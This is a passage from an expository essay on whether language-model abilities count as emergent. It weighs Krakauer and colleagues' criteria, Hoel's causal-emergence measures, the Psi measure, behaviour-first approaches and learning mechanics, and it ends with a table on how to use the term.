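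The small network that learned to add modulo 113 is a better candidate for emergence, although no one claimed that its size made it emergent. Its five frequencies are a novel basis, and it correctly answers sums it didn't see in training. Simple formulas can replace most of its neurons, which is good evidence of compression. Nanda and colleagues found all this without changing the network's size.

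Krakauer and colleagues regard Othello-GPT's internal board as a possible case of compression. A board is a natural coarse-graining of a game, because many different lists of moves lead to the same position, and only the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal. They think the evidence that the network uses its board to choose moves is weak. That seems too harsh, because editing the board changed the moves as expected. A more serious open question is whether the board makes the rest of the game's history irrelevant to the network's predictions. To test this, researchers can give the network two lists of moves that lead to the same position and see whether its predictions agree.

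Their other promising case is the attention to grammar that appeared in BERT during a sudden fall in the loss. It is less convincing because networks trained without this attention structure still learned a good deal of grammar.

### Trying to measure emergence

If emergence means that a coarse description works better than a detailed one, researchers should be able to measure how much better. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to do this since 2013 with a quantity called effective information. The researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, then calculates how many bits of information the chosen state provides about the next one. If the coarse description scores higher than the detailed one, Hoel calls the difference causal emergence.

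*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random. The eighth state always leads to itself. The effective information is 3 − (7/8)·log₂ 7, or about 0.54 bits. If we group the first seven states as "moving" and call the eighth "stuck", each of these two states always leads to itself. The effective information is then 1 bit, a gain of about 0.46 (Hoel gives 0.45).

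But the gain depends on how often the researcher chooses each state. In the detailed version, the system starts in a "moving" state seven times out of eight. If the researcher keeps those odds after grouping the states, the effective information is still 0.54 bits and the gain disappears. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, arguing, among other things, that the coarse description has no advantage if the states keep their observed frequencies.

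Renzo Comolatti and Hoel replied in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They agreed that the overall effective information shows no gain under observed frequencies, but found gains in every other combination of measure and frequencies they tried. They also argued that causation shouldn't depend on how often events occur. This is reasonable, since someone testing a light switch tries both positions, however often each is normally used. But it means the measured amount of emergence depends partly on a choice by the researcher.

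In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the original measure missed some cases and replaces it. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system always moves at random within its current group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the original theory finds no emergence. The new theory leaves out the part of the measure that grows with the number of states. Its score rises from 0.33 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups, so it finds substantial emergence. Since two versions of one theory disagree about a system this simple, we shouldn't expect a definite answer for a language model.

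Large systems are a further obstacle because they have too many possible groupings to search. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and 20 states in about 52 trillion, and a network of just 20 on-off neurons has over a million states. Hoel proposes a shortcut that avoids this search, but demonstrates it on small examples. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) adds that the method requires researchers to know the system's detailed dynamics beforehand. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because their rules are known exactly.

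Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, applied a different measure to a real, though small, network. It had 500 fixed random units and a small trained layer, which learned to predict the next step of chaotic systems. The measure is

Ψ = (what the learned summary reveals about its own next value) − (the sum of what each unit reveals about that value).

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence, but Ψ was negative throughout training. The sum counts shared information once for each unit that carries it. If 500 units carried the same 0.1 units of information, the sum would be 50, even though together they carried only 0.1. Rajpal and Goodman correct for overlap between pairs of units but not among larger groups, so they interpret only changes in Ψ. Ψ fell for about ten epochs and then rose for the rest of training. When they trained networks on scrambled targets, Ψ fell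 but never recovered. This is good evidence that the later rise depends on learning the task, but it doesn't establish whether the network ever had an emergent property.

They also measured whether the learned summary still depended on the detailed settings of the network, such as how strongly it responded to its input. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, where 1 means no detectable dependence. This is close to testing what Krakauer and colleagues want to know, whether the small-scale details stop mattering. However, part of the rise also occurred with scrambled targets. The method also requires many versions of the network and a task whose true underlying variables are known, and neither is normally available for a large language model.

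### Too narrow and too broad

Krakauer and colleagues say they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything a language model does. It also conflicts with their own examples of emergence, which include response patterns in model visual cells that arise from maximising the information passed between cells. An optimised system can therefore show emergence, so knowing that an ability came from training isn't enough to decide whether it is emergent.

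They also argue that claims of emergence become weaker the more information language contains about the world. In the extreme case, a model would match every detail of its environment and need no coarse-grained description. Real models are far from this extreme. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each token carries 2.7 bits of information (a loss of about 1.9 nats) and each parameter stores 16 bits, the text contains over three times as much information as the model could hold. The model therefore has to compress the text, though the result may still be too messy to count as a simpler theory.

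In another respect, the conditions are too easy to meet. Principal component analysis replaces many variables with a few new ones that often describe fresh data well. It arguably satisfies the conditions on compression, novel bases and generalisation, but few people would call the result emergent. Requiring "at least some" of the five conditions is too loose a test unless researchers also say which are essential. The best candidate is the one Krakauer and colleagues call the minimum, a coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system does.

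### Describing behaviour before explaining it

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) propose starting with a model's observable behaviour. They imagine a "Newformer", a model that beats every transformer but works in a completely different way and is too expensive for anyone to train again. Methods for studying attention heads would be useless on it. But researchers could still test whether it repeats itself, copies from its input or learns from examples in the prompt, provided they had a good catalogue of such behaviours.

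Benchmarks can't supply this catalogue, because they measure how well a model does what their designers thought to test. Researchers discovered that GPT-2 would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR" when they looked at what it wrote. The study of induction heads also began with behaviour. In 2019, researchers noticed that transformers copy from their input. Others later found attention heads that do the copying, which led them to induction heads.

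Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. A good rule is short and removes a lot of uncertainty about the output. Describing a model with such rules is also coarse-graining, but of its outputs rather than its internal activity. Fluid dynamics offers some support for this approach, since physicists wrote down its main equations in the first half of the nineteenth century, when the existence of molecules was still in dispute.

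Holtzman and colleagues disagree with Krakauer and colleagues more about the word than about the research. Holtzman and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if it is hard to predict from the dynamics of the system's parts, so a behaviour would become less emergent as researchers learned to explain it. For Krakauer and colleagues, finding a compact mechanism justifies the word. If someone could predict from a few variables when induction heads will form, the case for emergence would be weaker under Holtzman's definition and stronger under Krakauer's. Krakauer's definition is more useful for judging evidence because it doesn't depend on how much researchers know.

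### The view that networks are emergent by nature

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík says he thinks neural networks have genuinely emergent abilities. He agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that a definition based on jumps in a graph is superficial, and that a proper one has to refer to what happens inside the network. But he considers the emergence already established, because simple neurons interact nonlinearly to produce abilities that no single neuron has. Following Bedau, he suggests that the only way to find out what abilities a network will have is to train it.

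Havlík cites the finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights. This shows that the details of a training run are unpredictable, though the overall result may still be predictable. PolyPythias found that task performance was largely stable across random seeds. A coarse-grained theory needs large-scale properties like this, which survive changes in the details.

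He also claims that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from a description of its neurons, even in principle. Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition is a counterexample, since they explained the ability from the network's weights and activity. His criterion is also too broad. It would count a pocket calculator's multiplication as emergent because no single transistor can multiply, even though the designers know exactly why the calculator can.

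### Laws without mechanisms

Simon and colleagues defend studying regularities that nobody can yet explain. Kepler's, Boyle's, Hooke's and Ohm's laws all began as unexplained regularities. The researchers expect a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", to develop similarly. In their analogy, learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, and the study of circuits inside trained networks would be its biology.

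One example that began as an observed pattern now has a partial mechanism. It is the sharpness of the loss, which is the loss's greatest curvature with respect to the parameters. When researchers train on all the data at every step with a learning rate of η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.01 and λ is 150, the factor is −0.5, so the network overshoots the minimum but settles down. If λ is 250, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. The change happens when λ passes 200, which is 2/η.

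This explains why 2/η is special but not why training stays there instead of diverging. Researchers later showed that the growing swings push the network towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. Equations based on this idea closely match real training runs. Researchers still don't know why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

Learning mechanics also provides some of the coarse-graining that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. In a very wide network, theorists can replace individual neurons with a distribution of neurons, much as fluid dynamics describes a fluid without tracking each molecule. Related work led to a way of setting up networks so that the best learning rate for a narrow network is nearly the best for a wide one. These theories describe training rather than abilities such as arithmetic or grammar. Simon and colleagues accept that the meaning of what a network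 has learned is hard to express mathematically, which is one reason they want to work with interpretability researchers.

A neural scaling law can be good science before anyone knows its cause. But it isn't evidence of emergence under the definition used by Krakauer and colleagues, who treat smooth scaling as a baseline. They would be more interested in a break in the scaling that came with a new internal organisation.

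### Doubts about generalisation

In a separate argument about intelligence, Krakauer and colleagues compare language models to calculators, which can do a great deal but can't adapt their methods to new kinds of problem. They say human intelligence does "more with less", as when people use the inverse-square law to understand gravity, electric charge and sound. They doubt that language models have shown this ability and point to cases where apparent skills proved fragile, though they also cite some evidence of real generalisation.

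These doubts date from 2025. Since then, language models have helped to solve some open problems in mathematics. A model can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found, so these results are strong evidence against the suggestion that language models mostly repeat what they have seen.

A model's success on open problems doesn't affect the argument about how to define emergence. The model could solve them with a few powerful concepts or with an enormous number of narrow tricks, and its proofs alone wouldn't show which. Someone can therefore reject the doubts about generalisation and still think that "emergence" requires evidence from inside the network.

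### Choosing a word

| What researchers have established | Suitable description |
|---|---|
| A score jumps between two sizes of model | A sudden gain in the score |
| The jump survives other metrics, more seeds and intermediate sizes | A sudden gain in ability |
| A structure forms inside the network and the ability depends on it | A learned mechanism, or part of one |
| A few internal variables predict the behaviour, and changing other details makes little difference | Emergence |

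Writers who discuss the 2022 results may still need the phrase "emergent ability", since the literature uses it. They can avoid most of the confusion by adding that it refers to a jump in performance with scale.
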